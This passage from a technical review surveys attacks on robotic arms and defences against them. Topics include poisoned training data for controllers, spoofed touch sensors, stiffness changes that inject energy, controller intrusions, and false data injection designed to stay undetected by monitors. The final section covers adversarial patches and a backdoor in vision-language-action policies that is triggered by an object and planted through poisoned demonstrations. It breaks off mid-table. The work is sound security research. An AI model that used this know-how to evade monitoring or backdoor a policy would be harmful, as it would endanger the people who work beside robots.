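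The attack adds δ times each recorded state to the state that follows it. Suppose the real system is x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), where x is the error and u is the control input, and the attacker chooses δ = −2. The altered data then fit x(t+1) = −1.1x(t) + u(t). To bring the error to zero in one step, the designer chooses u(t) = 1.1x(t). On the real system, this gives x(t+1) = 2x(t), so the error doubles at every step.

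The same reasoning works with many states. If the true system has the matrix A, the poisoned data describe A + δI. Each eigenvalue of the controlled system determines how fast one pattern of error grows or shrinks, and its apparent value is the true value plus δ. The designer chooses a controller that makes every apparent eigenvalue smaller than 1 in size. If |δ| is at least 2, every true eigenvalue is then larger than 1 in size, so every error pattern grows. With a smaller δ, at least one controller would stabilise both systems, and the designer might choose it.

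Digge and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation of a four-state chemical reactor. The design software found a controller that it rated stable, but the real system diverged. The attack also worked when they added moderate measurement noise.

A shift of this size should be easy to notice in an arm's records. With δ = −2, records taken every thousandth of a second would show a joint at 30 degrees jumping to about −30 degrees one sample later, although a real joint hardly moves in that time. A check against the joint's maximum speed would reject the jump. The simplest version of the attack also gives the same state two different values, one at the end of a step and another at the start of the next. A more complex version removes this contradiction by recomputing the whole trajectory, but in the reactor simulation the false trajectory then grew far beyond the true one within a few steps.

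These checks could still miss a more selective attack. Digge and colleagues suggest that an attacker who can estimate how the finished controller will behave might need much smaller changes. They did not test a defence. Whatever checks an engineer runs on the data, it would be sensible to try the new controller with low torque limits and nobody nearby. This trial would probably expose an unstable controller quickly, but it could miss a poisoned neural policy, which may behave normally until a chosen trigger appears.

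### Magnets that imitate touch

An attacker can also falsify contact readings by changing the object the arm picks up. In *PhantomTac*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this by hiding thin magnetic tags under ordinary-looking stickers such as barcodes.

The attack works on magnetic touch sensors, which contain a small magnet in a soft layer above several magnetic field detectors. Pressing the layer moves the magnet, and the sensor calculates the force from the change in the field. Some designs cancel outside fields by subtracting neighbouring detectors' readings from each other. This works for distant sources because their fields are nearly the same at each detector.

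Subtracting one detector's reading from the other's does not cancel the field of a nearby magnet, because the field falls with the cube of distance. If the detectors are 2 millimetres apart, the fields they measure from a source 100 millimetres away differ by about 6 percent. When the source is 3 millimetres from the closer detector, the difference is about 78 percent, and the sensor registers part of it as a force.

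In this threat model, the attacker needs brief access to the object or its packaging but not to the robot. The attacker must also know the sensor's brand and model, and can buy the same sensor to measure how it responds. The magnets are half a millimetre thick and need no battery. A single magnet produced a false force reading of about 4.2 newtons at right angles to the sensor's surface.

Zhang and colleagues tested the tags on a small Dofbot arm that closed its gripper on a paper box until the sensor read 1.3 to 2 newtons. Without a tag, all 20 trials succeeded. A tag that raised the reading made the gripper stop closing too early, and the arm dropped the box. With a tag that lowered the reading, the gripper kept closing until about 9 seconds into the task instead of 6.5 and crushed the box.

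The researchers also mounted a sensor on the hand of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which was supposed to touch a vase and withdraw. One tag made it withdraw before contact, and another made it keep pushing until the vase fell over.

Exact placement did not matter much. The success rate stayed above 95 percent when the gripper closed up to 8 millimetres from the intended spot, with 20 trials at each offset. But this test used only the tag that raises the reading, so it doesn't show how reliably an attacker could make the gripper crush something. The tags were tailored to one sensor model. A plain magnet disturbed four models from two manufacturers, but each model would need its own tag to produce a predictable false force reading.

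No person held the object in these tests. In a hand-over, a gripper that keeps tightening could squeeze a finger caught between it and the part. A false sideways force could also resemble the receiver's tug and make the gripper let go early. Zhang and colleagues also designed tags for sideways forces, but their robot tests used only forces at right angles to the sensor.

In *Phantom Force*, Kong, Zhang and Chau (2026) used radio interference to mislead a similar fingertip sensor. The sensor reported more than nine times the true force on average, and the reported direction was wrong by 65 degrees. The emitter had to be within a centimetre of the sensor, so it would be much harder to hide than a tag. The size of the false force varied widely, which suggests the attacker had little precise control over it.

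Kong and colleagues tested the effect on a grip only in simulation, where the reported force fell from about 35 newtons to almost zero. They expect that drop would make a controller tighten its grip. But in the physical experiment, the interference raised the reported force on average, so the two results don't demonstrate one complete attack.

The best defence is to compare the touch sensor's readings with other signals. Zhang and colleagues propose accepting a contact only if the gripper's motor current or joint torque also rises, or if the gripper slows down. If the motor works harder while the touch sensor shows little force, the controller should stop tightening. They don't report testing this defence. Friction in the gripper could make it hard to confirm a contact of only 1 or 2 newtons from motor current. A second touch sensor that doesn't use magnetism would check contact more directly.

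While the signals disagree, the controller should also freeze any load or stiffness estimate that depends on touch. Opening the gripper could drop the part, so holding the current grip may be safer unless a person's hand is in the gripper.

### How changing stiffness adds energy

A false force reading can do more harm if the controller uses it to set the arm's stiffness. Even if every stiffness value is within the permitted range, changing the stiffness at the wrong moment can be dangerous.

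The relevant property is passivity, which means the arm can store or absorb the energy a person puts into it but cannot keep returning more than it receives. *Learning Variable Impedance Skills from Demonstrations with Passivity Guarantee* (2023) explains that contact stays controlled when the robot does not become the main source of energy.

An arm that imitates a spring and damper has the energy

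E = ½Mẋ² + ½Kx²,

where x is the gripper's distance from its target, K the stiffness and M the virtual mass. If a person pushes with force F and the damping is B, the energy changes at the rate

dE/dt = Fẋ − Bẋ² + ½K̇x².

The first term is the energy the person supplies, and the second is the energy damping removes. The third term appears only when the stiffness changes. In *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization*, Dinc, Daş and colleagues (2026) identify this third term as the reason rising stiffness can break passivity.

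In the earlier example of a trapped worker, raising the stiffness from 300 to 1,300 newtons per metre added about 1.25 joules to the virtual spring. An attacker could do this repeatedly. The spring holds no energy once it has pushed the gripper back to its target, so the attacker can lower the stiffness to 300 without losing any. The next time the gripper is pushed away from its target, the attacker can raise the stiffness again, adding up to 1.25 joules per cycle, minus what damping removes.

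In *Generation of Time-Varying Impedance Attacks Against Haptic Shared Control Steering Systems*, Mohammadi and Malik (2023) simulated an attack of this kind on a motorised steering wheel that shares control with the driver. They assume the attacker can already read the torque sensors and command the motors. The attack makes the wheel behave like a spring and damper that add energy when the driver turns it. An adaptive controller lets the attacker do this without knowing the wheel's exact parameters.

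In the notation used here, their conditions for adding energy are

B < αM and ½K̇ + ½αḂ > αK

for some positive constant α. With constant damping, the stiffness must therefore grow at least exponentially. A cap on stiffness would end this growth, and a minimum damping would force the attacker to act faster. For a virtual mass of 5 kilograms and a damping of 77 newton-seconds per metre, the stiffness would have to rise from 300 to 2,500 newtons per metre in under 0.07 seconds. A rate limit could block that. It would not necessarily stop the slower cycle in the previous example, so the controller also has to keep track of energy.

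Dinc and colleagues do this at every control step. Their software chooses the closest permitted change to the requested stiffness that doesn't break passivity. If the virtual mass is constant, the condition along one axis is

½K̇x² ≤ Bẋ².

With the same damping, a gripper five centimetres off target and moving at 10 centimetres per second could stiffen by at most about 600 newtons per metre each second. When the gripper is held still, this limit falls to zero, so the arm could not stiffen against a trapped hand. The method can also vary the virtual mass, which allows the stiffness to change faster while the gripper moves but not while it is still.

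Tests of the method had people push a seven-joint Kinova Gen3 arm but did not include an attacker. The method assumes that the arm's masses and the outside force are known accurately, so a spoofed force reading could undermine its guarantee.

Another approach is an energy tank, which tracks the energy that damping has removed. The controller draws on this energy to increase stiffness. In *Visuo-Tactile Exploration of Unknown Rigid 3D Curvatures by Vision-Augmented Unified Force-Impedance Control* (2024), a software valve allows the stiffness to change only while the tank holds energy.

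The tank also needs a limit on how fast energy flows. *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks* (2025) notes that keeping the tank within its bounds ensures passivity only if the controller also restricts that flow. A tank that released one joule at once could accelerate a 5-kilogram mass from rest to about 0.6 metres per second.

*Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control* (2026) reports such jumps in robot tests with a one-joule tank. During start-up, the tank exceeded the passivity limit by 0.036 joules, compared with 0.002 joules for a method that limits how far the virtual spring can stretch. Both amounts are small, but no one in these tests was trying to make the controller fail.

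Even a perfectly passive arm can press too hard on a hand in its way, because a high, constant stiffness adds no energy but still makes the arm push forcefully. A separate limit that the adaptive controller cannot change has to protect against that force.

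## What can an intruder change in the controller or its network, and who would notice?

An intruder in the control computer can change the arm's behaviour directly by editing its gains, payload settings or program, whereas an adversary who places boxes beside the arm or hides magnets on its parts can only influence what the arm perceives. The intruder may also be able to falsify what the operator sees, so that the arm moves wrongly while every reading looks normal.

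### Five ways to change a factory arm

Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017) made the first systematic study of such attacks in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*. They broke into the controller of an ABB IRB140, a six-joint arm that can carry 6 kilograms and works inside a cage. The controller's main computer plans the motion, and a second computer drives the joint motors. A separate safety board, made mostly of relays and fixed circuits, stops the arm in dangerous conditions. The operator uses a teach pendant, a handheld touchscreen with a joystick and an emergency stop.

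Quarta and colleagues start from three requirements that any industrial robot should meet. Accuracy means the arm senses and moves within an acceptable margin of error. Safety means operators receive correct information and can stop the arm quickly. Integrity means bad control logic should not damage the robot. The study then describes five kinds of attack.

| What the intruder changes | Possible result | What the team did on the ABB arm |
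|---|---|---|
| Control settings | Inaccurate or unstable motion | Halved one gain, which shifted the path by less than 2 mm |
| The state shown to the operator | Someone approaches a live arm | Showed a false state on the pendant |
| The arm's real state | The arm changes mode without the operator's knowledge | No test; this arm has a physical mode switch |
| The robot's program | Hidden defects or different motions | Gained the file access needed |
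| Calibration data | Sudden or erratic joint motion | Prepared false data but never started the arm |

The false display violates only the safety requirement, while each of the other attacks can violate all three.

The first test changed the proportional gain of the arm's first joint while the arm was supposed to move in a straight line. A deviation of 2 millimetres can ruin a precisely machined part but would rarely matter to someone standing nearby. More extreme settings could make the joint overshoot or oscillate. The team did not try them because they might have broken the robot, so the experiment gives no upper limit on the deviation.

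An intruder can also change the payload setting. If they enter 4 kilograms for a 1.5-kilogram part, a controller that compensates for weight pushes upwards with about 25 newtons more force than the part needs. An adaptive controller may correct the value after a while, which limits the harm but also removes the evidence.

In the second test, the pendant showed that the motors were off and the arm was in manual mode. In fact, the motors were on and the arm was in automatic mode, ready to run a program that an intruder could load. A worker who trusted the display could have walked into the cell. The emergency stop on this pendant would still have worked because it has its own electrical connection to the safety board, but Quarta and colleagues warn that a person may react too slowly to a sudden movement.

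Calibration data relate the sensor readings to the true joint angles. If someone changes these data while the arm is at rest, the controller calculates a position error that does not exist and may drive the joint to correct it. The team prepared files meant to push the joints beyond their mechanical limits, and the technician who normally operated the robot reviewed them and confirmed that the result would be destructive. The evidence for this attack is therefore the technician's judgement and the team's reading of the control software.

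All this was possible because the controller ran software without checking who had written it and its "encrypted" settings files were easy to decode. ABB fixed or mitigated the flaws after the researchers reported them. As a more lasting remedy, Quarta and colleagues recommend digital signatures, which let a controller reject any program or settings file that the manufacturer or owner has not approved. They also recommend a switch wired directly to the controller for confirming important changes of state, so that a compromised pendant can't make those changes alone.

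Some cobots lack such a switch. On ABB's two-armed YuMi, the operator changes between manual and automatic mode in software. The researchers found signs in its code that an intruder could change the mode too, but had no YuMi to test this on. Whether an intruder can also tamper with the limits that protect people depends on how the manufacturer builds the safety functions.

### Who can reach the controller?

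Quarta and colleagues searched public indexes of Internet-connected devices and found 28 robots with a visible file-transfer service. They also found more than 1,000 industrial routers of a brand that robot makers resell for remote maintenance. For ethical reasons they did not try to connect to the robots, so some may have been better protected than they looked.

The team also sent a survey to 50 robotics experts, of whom 20 replied. Eight considered a cyberattack on a robot realistic and nine did not. Only one of the eight was a developer in industry. Five of the 18 who answered the question had controllers accessible from the Internet, and 13 of 17 had never had their computer systems audited. These numbers are too small to describe industry as a whole, and more than half of the respondents worked in academia.

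Arms that plan their own motions often have another entry point. The planner may run on a separate computer and send target positions to a program on the robot controller called a motion server. In *Robot Motion Servers*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warns that servers for many makes of robot do not adequately check where these positions come from. Someone with access to the same network and enough knowledge of the robot could partly control its movements. CISA based the warning on a later study by Quarta, three members of the 2017 team and a colleague at the security company Trend Micro.

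The planner's collision checks can't catch the false targets, because these reach the controller after planning is finished. The alert recommends isolating the link between the two computers, if possible with a dedicated cable. An attacker would then have to be on site to send false targets.

### A severe flaw in a widely used cobot

In May 2026, Universal Robots disclosed a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs its cobots. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. One of the software's network interfaces, the Dashboard Server, passed text it received to the operating system without first making it harmless. An attacker could run commands on the robot's control computer without a password.

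The attack works only if the Dashboard Server is on and the attacker can reach it over the network. Version 5.25.1 fixes the flaw. Owners who can't update immediately can turn the server off, restrict it to trusted computers, and put the robot behind a firewall. Universal Robots says company firewalls normally block direct access from the Internet.

That is less reassuring once an intruder is inside the company. Vera Mens of the security firm Claroty, who found the flaw, told SecurityWeek that factory networks are often "flat", meaning nothing separates the robots from other machines (*Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*). An intruder who takes over one office computer may then be able to reach every cobot. She considers control of a single cobot the least severe outcome, though it may endanger people.

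A robot may stay in service for decades, and updating it can take a long time because its owner may fear that an update will stop production or change how the robot moves. Quarta and colleagues cite a manager at the robot maker FANUC who said unplanned downtime can cost up to $20,000 a minute.

Sources disagree on whether anyone has used the flaw in a real attack. Universal Robots wrote on 11 May that CISA had received no reports of exploitation, and CISA's *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026) repeated this three days later. The official record, as reproduced by GCVE (2026), shows that CISA rated exploitation as "none" on 8 May. But PT Security's *PT-2026-38911 · Universal Robots · Polyscope* (2026), a database entry updated on 31 May, describes the flaw as "confirmed to be exploited in the wild," though it gives no source, victim or date.

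OffSeq's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* (2026) reported that there was still no evidence of exploitation as of 30 October. CISA had not added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and the usual public collections contained no code for exploiting it. PT Security's claim therefore has no visible support, although some attacks go unnoticed or unreported.

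The score of 9.8 measures how easy the attack is and how much control it gives, so it is a poor guide to how often attackers will try it. In October, a statistical forecast in GCVE's copy of the record put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about 3 percent. An owner with an exposed cobot should still update, since an update is a small burden compared with an injury.

### Has an attack ever injured anyone?

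No publicly documented cyberattack on a robotic arm appears to have injured anyone. Headlines about robot "attacks" usually refer to accidents. Fortune (2023) describes one such accident at Tesla's factory in Texas, based on a report in The Information that cites two unnamed witnesses. In 2021, an engineer began work on three robots without realising that only two were off. The third pinned him against a surface and drew blood from his back and arm. An intruder could cause a similar accident by falsifying a pendant display to show that a running robot is off.

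The best-documented attack on physical machinery is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. It altered the commands to the machines while replaying normal sensor readings to the operators. A Georgia Tech robotics laboratory's page, *Cyberattack resilient motion control*, cites Stuxnet as evidence that false data attacks on motion control are "far from being merely hypothetical." Stuxnet proves that the method works on industrial machines, but it attacked centrifuges rather than robotic arms, and people don't stand beside centrifuges to take parts from them.

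Experts disagree about how many other attacks have caused physical damage. Control Global's *There have been many publicly documented control system cyberattacks* reports the specialist Sinclair's view that Stuxnet is the only fully documented case. The columnist disagrees, but he lists the cause of a well-known 2014 incident at a German steel mill as unknown. Quarta and colleagues had cited that incident as a successful attack.

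The lack of known injuries from intrusions is weak evidence that none have happened. Injury records lack detail, and an intruder who falsifies the readings produces normal logs, which may lead an investigator to blame a mechanical fault or the victim.

### How false readings hide a false motion

False data injection means replacing sensor readings or commands with false ones on their way to or from the controller. An intruder who changes only the commands is easy to catch because the readings show the arm leaving its path. Ueda and Blevins (2024) worked out how an intruder can change both the commands and the readings so that they always agree, in *Affine Transformation-based Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks*.

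They consider a controller that sends joint speeds over a network and receives joint angles in return. If u is the commanded speed and q the joint angle, the arm obeys

q̇ = u.

The intruder replaces the command with S_u u + d_u and the reading with S_x q + d_x. Each S is a multiplier (a matrix if there are several joints), and each d is a constant offset. The reading that reaches the controller, q̃, then changes at the rate

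dq̃/dt = S_x S_u u + S_x d_u.

The controller sees a normal arm if this rate equals u and the first reading is correct. That gives three conditions:

- S_x S_u = I. The change to the readings exactly undoes the change to the commands. (I is the identity matrix, or simply 1 for a single joint.)
- S_x q(0) + d_x = q(0). The first false reading equals the true starting angle.
- d_u = 0. The intruder adds no constant speed to the commands.

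Suppose a joint starts at 10 degrees and the controller commands it to move by +20 degrees. The intruder reverses the command, so S_u = −1, and the joint moves to −10 degrees. The intruder also alters the position reading, using S_x = −1 and d_x = 20 to turn −10 into 30, which is the reading the controller would receive if the joint had moved as commanded.

| Attack | Movement commanded | Movement performed | True final angle | Angle reported |
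|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +20° | +20° | 30° | 30° |
| Reversal | +20° | −20° | −10° | 30° |
| Fourfold enlargement | +20° | +80° | 90° | 30° |

In the reversal, a gripper 80 centimetres from the joint ends up about 55 centimetres from the position the controller calculates. The enlargement also makes the joint turn four times as fast, so if the controller commands 20 degrees per second, the gripper moves at 1.1 metres per second instead of 0.28. A speed limit or distance check that relies on the same false readings would not detect these errors.

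The intruder doesn't need to know the planned path or how the controller works. The false readings respond correctly to any command, including test signals. Some detectors add a small secret variation, called a watermark, to the commands and check that it reappears in the readings. This exposes a replayed recording, which lacks the current watermark, but not the attack of Ueda and Blevins, because its false readings contain the watermark too.

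To hide a reversed motion, the intruder has to control traffic in both directions and know the arm's starting posture. If a joint starts at 10 degrees but the intruder thinks it starts at 12, the intruder will subtract the true angle from 24 instead of 20, and the first reading will jump to 14. A controller that checks for impossible jumps could catch this. The false motion must also stay within the joint limits and away from singularities, or the arm may report a fault.

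### The distorted smiley face

Ueda and Blevins tested the idea on a six-joint FANUC arm that was supposed to draw a smiley face in the air. Without an attack, the average error at the gripper was 1.7 millimetres. In a first attack, they reduced the commands to a quarter of their original size and left the readings unchanged. An adaptive detector estimated the reduction and compensated for it, so the arm still drew the face correctly. The average error rose only to 2.3 millimetres, and most of the increase occurred while the detector was learning.

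They then ran three attacks that changed both commands and readings. One rescaled the joint movements, one reversed them, and one mixed the movements of neighbouring joints. The real arm drew a distorted face each time, but the readings that reached the controller showed an average error of 1.7 millimetres, the same as without an attack.

The offsets printed for two of the three attacks do not match the starting posture, so the first readings should have jumped. This is probably a misprint, because the observed errors were normal, but it makes it unclear whether the rescaling enlarged or shrank the motion.

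The detector failed because it learned from the falsified readings. It estimates a number β, the fraction of each command that the arm seems to carry out. A value of 1 means no attack. It predicts the gripper's motion from its current estimate β̂, and the prediction error e changes according to

ė = (β̂ − 1)J(q̃)u − k₁e,

where J is the Jacobian and k₁ a positive gain. The true β has dropped out of the equation. The estimate that best fits the data is 1, whatever the intruder is doing to the arm. This resembles the adaptive controllers that settle on wrong parameters because those parameters explain the data, except that here someone has arranged the data deliberately.

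The attack is simplest when each joint responds independently and in proportion to its speed command, as on many industrial arms. It is harder when the controller sends torques, because the arm's weight then affects the response. In *Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks on Encrypted Bilateral Teleoperation System*, Kwon, Kawase and colleagues (2024) could secretly reverse the joint that turns about the vertical axis on a torque-controlled two-joint arm. Reversing the joint that lifts the arm would reveal the attack, because gravity pulls down whichever way the joint turns.

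Many arms compensate for gravity in their local controller, which makes them easier to command from a distance. Kwon and colleagues show that this also removes an obstacle to attack, so an intruder can reverse the lifting joint undetected.

Georgia Tech lists a later paper, from October 2026, on attacks that vary over time. These attacks avoid an earlier constraint on timing and let the attacker choose where the robot ends up. The laboratory has also worked on defences, including a 2025 paper on protecting remotely operated robots and a paper accepted in 2026 on classifying false data attacks on arms and compensating for them.

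Whether people notice depends on where they are. Someone working next to the arm would see it turn the wrong way, though perhaps too late to avoid it. An operator in another building who has only the readings would see nothing unusual.

### Encryption that lets changes through

Encrypting the traffic should make messages hard to falsify, since an intruder can't read them. With ordinary encryption, however, the controller has to decrypt the readings before it can use them, so an intruder in that computer can see everything. Encrypted control avoids this by using homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers. A remote controller can then compute commands without decrypting the readings or the gains.

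Unfortunately, an intruder can calculate with the encrypted numbers as well. In the ElGamal scheme that Kwon and colleagues used, the part of the encrypted message that contains the number m has the form

c = m·hʳ mod p,

where h and p are public and r is a secret random number. Multiplying c by k gives a valid encryption of km. The intruder can choose k = −1 and reverse a command without knowing what it was. Cryptographers call this property malleability.

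Kwon and colleagues demonstrated this attack on two linked arms. A person in Atlanta moved one arm, and the other, in Tokyo, copied the motion and sent back the forces it met. During the attack, the Tokyo arm turned in the opposite direction. When the arm hit a metal block, the attack also reversed the reported force, so the contact felt consistent with the motion the operator expected.

An attempt to double the motion failed because it required halving some of the encrypted numbers. The scheme works only with whole numbers, so halving odd ones gives wrong results. The decrypted values were far outside the normal range, and anyone monitoring the system would have noticed. The laboratory has since used a similar effect as a defence, in an encrypted adaptive controller that Blevins and Ueda published in 2025 with an "overflow trap" against injected data.

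In the Atlanta experiment, the team built the attack into its own control software instead of breaking in, and started it at the same moment as the arms. A real intruder would have to intercept the link and synchronise changes in both directions, although delays caused the researchers no serious trouble in their set-up.

Adding a message authentication code to each message would stop this kind of tampering in transit. The sender computes the code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver rejects any message whose code does not match. A running counter inside the message prevents replays. But an intruder who takes over the controller, or any other computer that holds the key, can produce valid codes.

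### Detecting an attack from the arm's motion

When an intruder is already inside, the defender can check whether the arm behaves as physics predicts. The difference between measured and predicted behaviour is the residual, which Jia and colleagues' arm used to detect collisions. Longari, Jannone and colleagues, in *Janus*, use a similar residual to detect attacks. They write the torque an attacker adds as τ_K and construct a residual r that follows it:

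ṙ = K_I(τ_K − r).

With a gain K_I of 50 per second, the residual reaches 95 percent of the added torque after 60 milliseconds. When the residual exceeds a threshold, an alarm sounds and the controller then stops the motors until someone restarts it.

An intruder could switch off such a detector if it ran alongside the other control software. Janus therefore uses TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors that divides one chip into a normal and a secure part. The control software runs in the normal part and cannot reach the detector in the secure part. A timer regularly interrupts the control software to run the detector's check, and the position and motor-current sensors send their data to the secure part first.

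Longari and colleagues tested the detector in a simulation of a heavy two-joint arm with one-metre links. They ran each attack on four paths and processed the residual in three ways.

| Attack | Detected | Largest deviation from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Noise or a sudden offset in the position signal | all tests, within 0.08 s | 2.3 mm |
| Motor torque fixed at a constant value | all tests, within 0.39 s | 52 mm |
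| Changed control gains | 37 of 48 tests | 88 mm |
| Slowly growing offset in the position signal | 10 of 24 tests | 281 mm |

Sudden attacks are detected immediately, even when they barely move the arm. A slowly growing offset produces only a small, steady residual, and in the worst case the arm strayed 28 centimetres without triggering an alarm. Longari and colleagues argue that slow attacks pose a limited threat of physical damage. That may be true for an arm in a cage, but a cobot that strays 28 centimetres can reach a worker whom the planner meant to avoid by two centimetres.

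A worker who pushes the arm also adds torque, so the residual alone can't distinguish a push from an attack. If the threshold is low enough to catch subtle attacks, the arm will stop whenever someone touches it. If the arm adapts to unknown loads, its model may also adapt to a slow attack as if the payload had changed.

The check took 1.4 milliseconds on the test board. An arm with 1,000 control cycles a second has only 1 millisecond per cycle, so it would need a faster chip or have to run the check less often. Janus also relies on the sensors and the high-level controller that supplies the path being correct. If an intruder reverses the commands before they reach the arm, the sensor readings still match what the motors do, and the residual stays near zero.

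### Why a lower threshold is not enough

Making an alarm more sensitive to slow attacks also makes ordinary noise more likely to trigger it. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of remotely operated walking robots, cites detection rates of 35 to 75 percent for standard residual detectors at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. Detection rates fall further if the attacker knows part of the robot's model.

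A false-alarm rate of 5 percent is too high for a detector that makes thousands of decisions an hour. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (Zhang, Afroze and colleagues, 2026) studied a detector for a surgical robot that checks the motion every 227 milliseconds, or about 15,850 times an hour. At 5 percent, it would raise almost 800 false alarms an hour. To average one false alarm in an eight-hour shift, the rate would have to be below 0.001 percent.

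The RAVEN II team added false data to recordings of normal operation. Their neural network could detect a sudden jump of 0.019 degrees in a joint reading, but a change spread evenly over 227 milliseconds had to reach 0.174 degrees to be detected. The network therefore misses any drift slower than about 0.77 degrees per second, however large it eventually becomes. If the same limit applied to the shoulder of a larger arm and its reading drifted by 0.7 degrees per second, a gripper 80 centimetres from the joint would move about 10 centimetres in 10 seconds.

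An intruder can alter a joint's reported angle in a way that looks like wear. With a 500-gram load, one joint's reported angle drifted 0.8 degrees from its true value in six hours because the drive cables stretched. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second test, which runs about once an hour and uses an external angle sensor. When a cable stretches, the error in that joint's angle changes together with the difference between two other motors' readings, so if only the error changes, someone may have altered the joint's reading.

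The team checked this test on one joint, and an intruder who also falsifies the other readings might defeat it. An hourly test can protect the quality of the work but is much too slow to protect a person beside the arm.

### A camera the controller cannot reach

The most direct way to expose a false reading is to measure the arm with something the intruder does not control. In *ViSTR-GP*, Aftabi, Samaha and colleagues (2025) mounted a camera above a robot on a small assembly line and kept it separate from the robot's controller. Their software picks the arm out of each video frame, estimates the joint angles from its outline, and compares them with the angles the controller reports. In the one-joint example, the camera would show the joint at −10 degrees while the controller reported 30.

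The software first learns how much the two sets of angles differ in normal operation, including how the differences vary over time and between joints. This training needs no examples of attacks. The software then raises an alarm when a difference is too large to be normal.

The team tested the camera system with replay attacks, in which the controller reported a normal recorded cycle while the gripper strayed by less than a centimetre. It raised the alarm earlier and more often than three other detectors, and its advantage was greatest for the smallest deviations. This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but the robot repeated the same cycle. A detector for an arm that replans constantly would need training data from a much wider range of motions.

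Like the planner's camera, a single overhead camera can lose sight of the arm behind a worker. The image also changes much less when the gripper moves straight up or down than when it moves sideways. A second camera at the side would help. Engineers could instead fit a second set of angle sensors to the joints. People can't block these sensors, but they need their own wiring so that the intruder can't falsify their readings too.

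The planner's existing camera could do the same job only if its images reach the monitor without passing through the compromised computer. The monitor also needs its own way to cut power to the motors, because the intruder can make the controller ignore a stop command.

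## Do arms run by learned policies fail in new ways?

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy does the work of the map, the planner and part of the controller in one neural network. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe the usual design. An image encoder turns camera pictures into lists of numbers, a language model combines these with an instruction such as "put the bottle in the pot", and an action decoder converts the result into a command. A typical command has seven numbers:

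a = (Δx, Δy, Δz, Δα, Δβ, Δγ, g).

The first three shift the gripper, the next three turn it, and g opens or closes it. An ordinary motor controller then carries out the command.

Most VLA policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations. Training adjusts the network to reduce

−Σ log π(aₜ | oₜ, l),

where oₜ stands for the camera images and joint readings up to time t, l for the instruction, aₜ for what the human demonstrator did next, and π for the probability the network gives to that action. No term in this sum measures the distance to an obstacle. An optimisation-based planner at least has a penalty for coming too close, whereas a VLA policy avoids a shelf or a hand only as far as the demonstrators avoided similar ones in similar scenes.

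The network also produces an action for every input, even when the task is impossible. It never signals that no route exists, which helps explain why arms run by OpenVLA and π0.5 drifted into the boxes that left classical planners without a route.

Learned policies often fail even without an attacker. Most of the experiments below use LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks. According to *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), OpenVLA completes 76.5 percent of LIBERO runs under normal conditions and π0.5 completes 94.2 percent. Any measure of an attack's success has to account for the runs that would have failed anyway.

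### Printed patterns that mislead the policy

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern whose colours an attacker has tuned, using a copy of some policy, to disturb the policy's output. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, tuned one on FastWAM, a policy that outputs 32 actions at a time. They searched for the colours that maximised

D = 1 − cos φ,

where φ is the angle between two lists of the network's internal values, one computed with the patch in view and the other without it. The values come from the last stage before the network produces its actions, so a large change there is likely to change the motion.

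In simulation, the researchers laid the patch, a 25-centimetre square, under the object the arm had to pick up. They then tried the same patch on other policies not used in the tuning, including LaWAM. Each figure below is the success rate over 400 runs.

| Policy | No patch | Random pattern | Tuned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |

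On FastWAM, a random pattern causes more than half of the loss, so much of the effect comes from having an unfamiliar square on the table. On LaWAM, the random pattern causes a loss of only 7 points, compared with 62 for the tuned one. The LaWAM result is good evidence that a patch can transfer to a policy its maker never had access to. The attacker can also choose which object the arm will mishandle by moving the same patch under that object.

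Real arms are vulnerable too. Wang, Han and colleagues (*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, 2026) printed a patch with 18-centimetre sides and mounted it facing the camera above a ROKAE arm that ran OpenVLA. Their attacker needs some information from inside the model but, by default, sees only the first 40 camera frames of a task. In 50 trials per condition, the patch cut the success rate from 72 to 12 percent on one task and from 58 to 8 percent on another. They compared the patch with an empty scene instead of a random pattern, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from tuning the patch's pattern.

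A third test gives a weaker result. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, put an earlier type of patch in front of a seven-joint Franka arm running a policy called π0-fast. The arm failed in 42.5 percent of 200 trials, and in one it lost control and crashed into a rubbish bin. But the patch may have caused few of these failures, because versions of the same policy that the team had prepared for another experiment failed in 40 percent of trials without an attack.

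How often a patch causes failure depends heavily on the policy. In simulation, the same type of patch caused failure in every OpenVLA run but in only 25 percent of π0-fast runs. Li and colleagues suspect that OpenVLA is easier to attack because it encodes actions more simply.

Most patches only disrupt the task. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes natural-looking patches meant to drive the policy towards one action the attacker has chosen whenever the patch is visible. If that action were a downward movement, the arm could press on whatever lay beneath it, which is more directly dangerous than a failed grasp.

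### Objects that switch the goal

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), the trigger is an ordinary object. The attack, GoBA, requires no access to the policy. The attacker adds recordings to a public training set, each showing the arm picking up the trigger object from the table, whatever the instruction was. A developer who trains a policy on these recordings builds in the backdoor without noticing.

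Zhou and colleagues used a box with a toxic warning label as the trigger and made 10 percent of the recordings malicious (five or six for every 50 clean ones). They tested two policies on LIBERO and sorted the runs with the trigger by whether the arm touched nothing, tried to carry out the attacker's task, or completed it.

| | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
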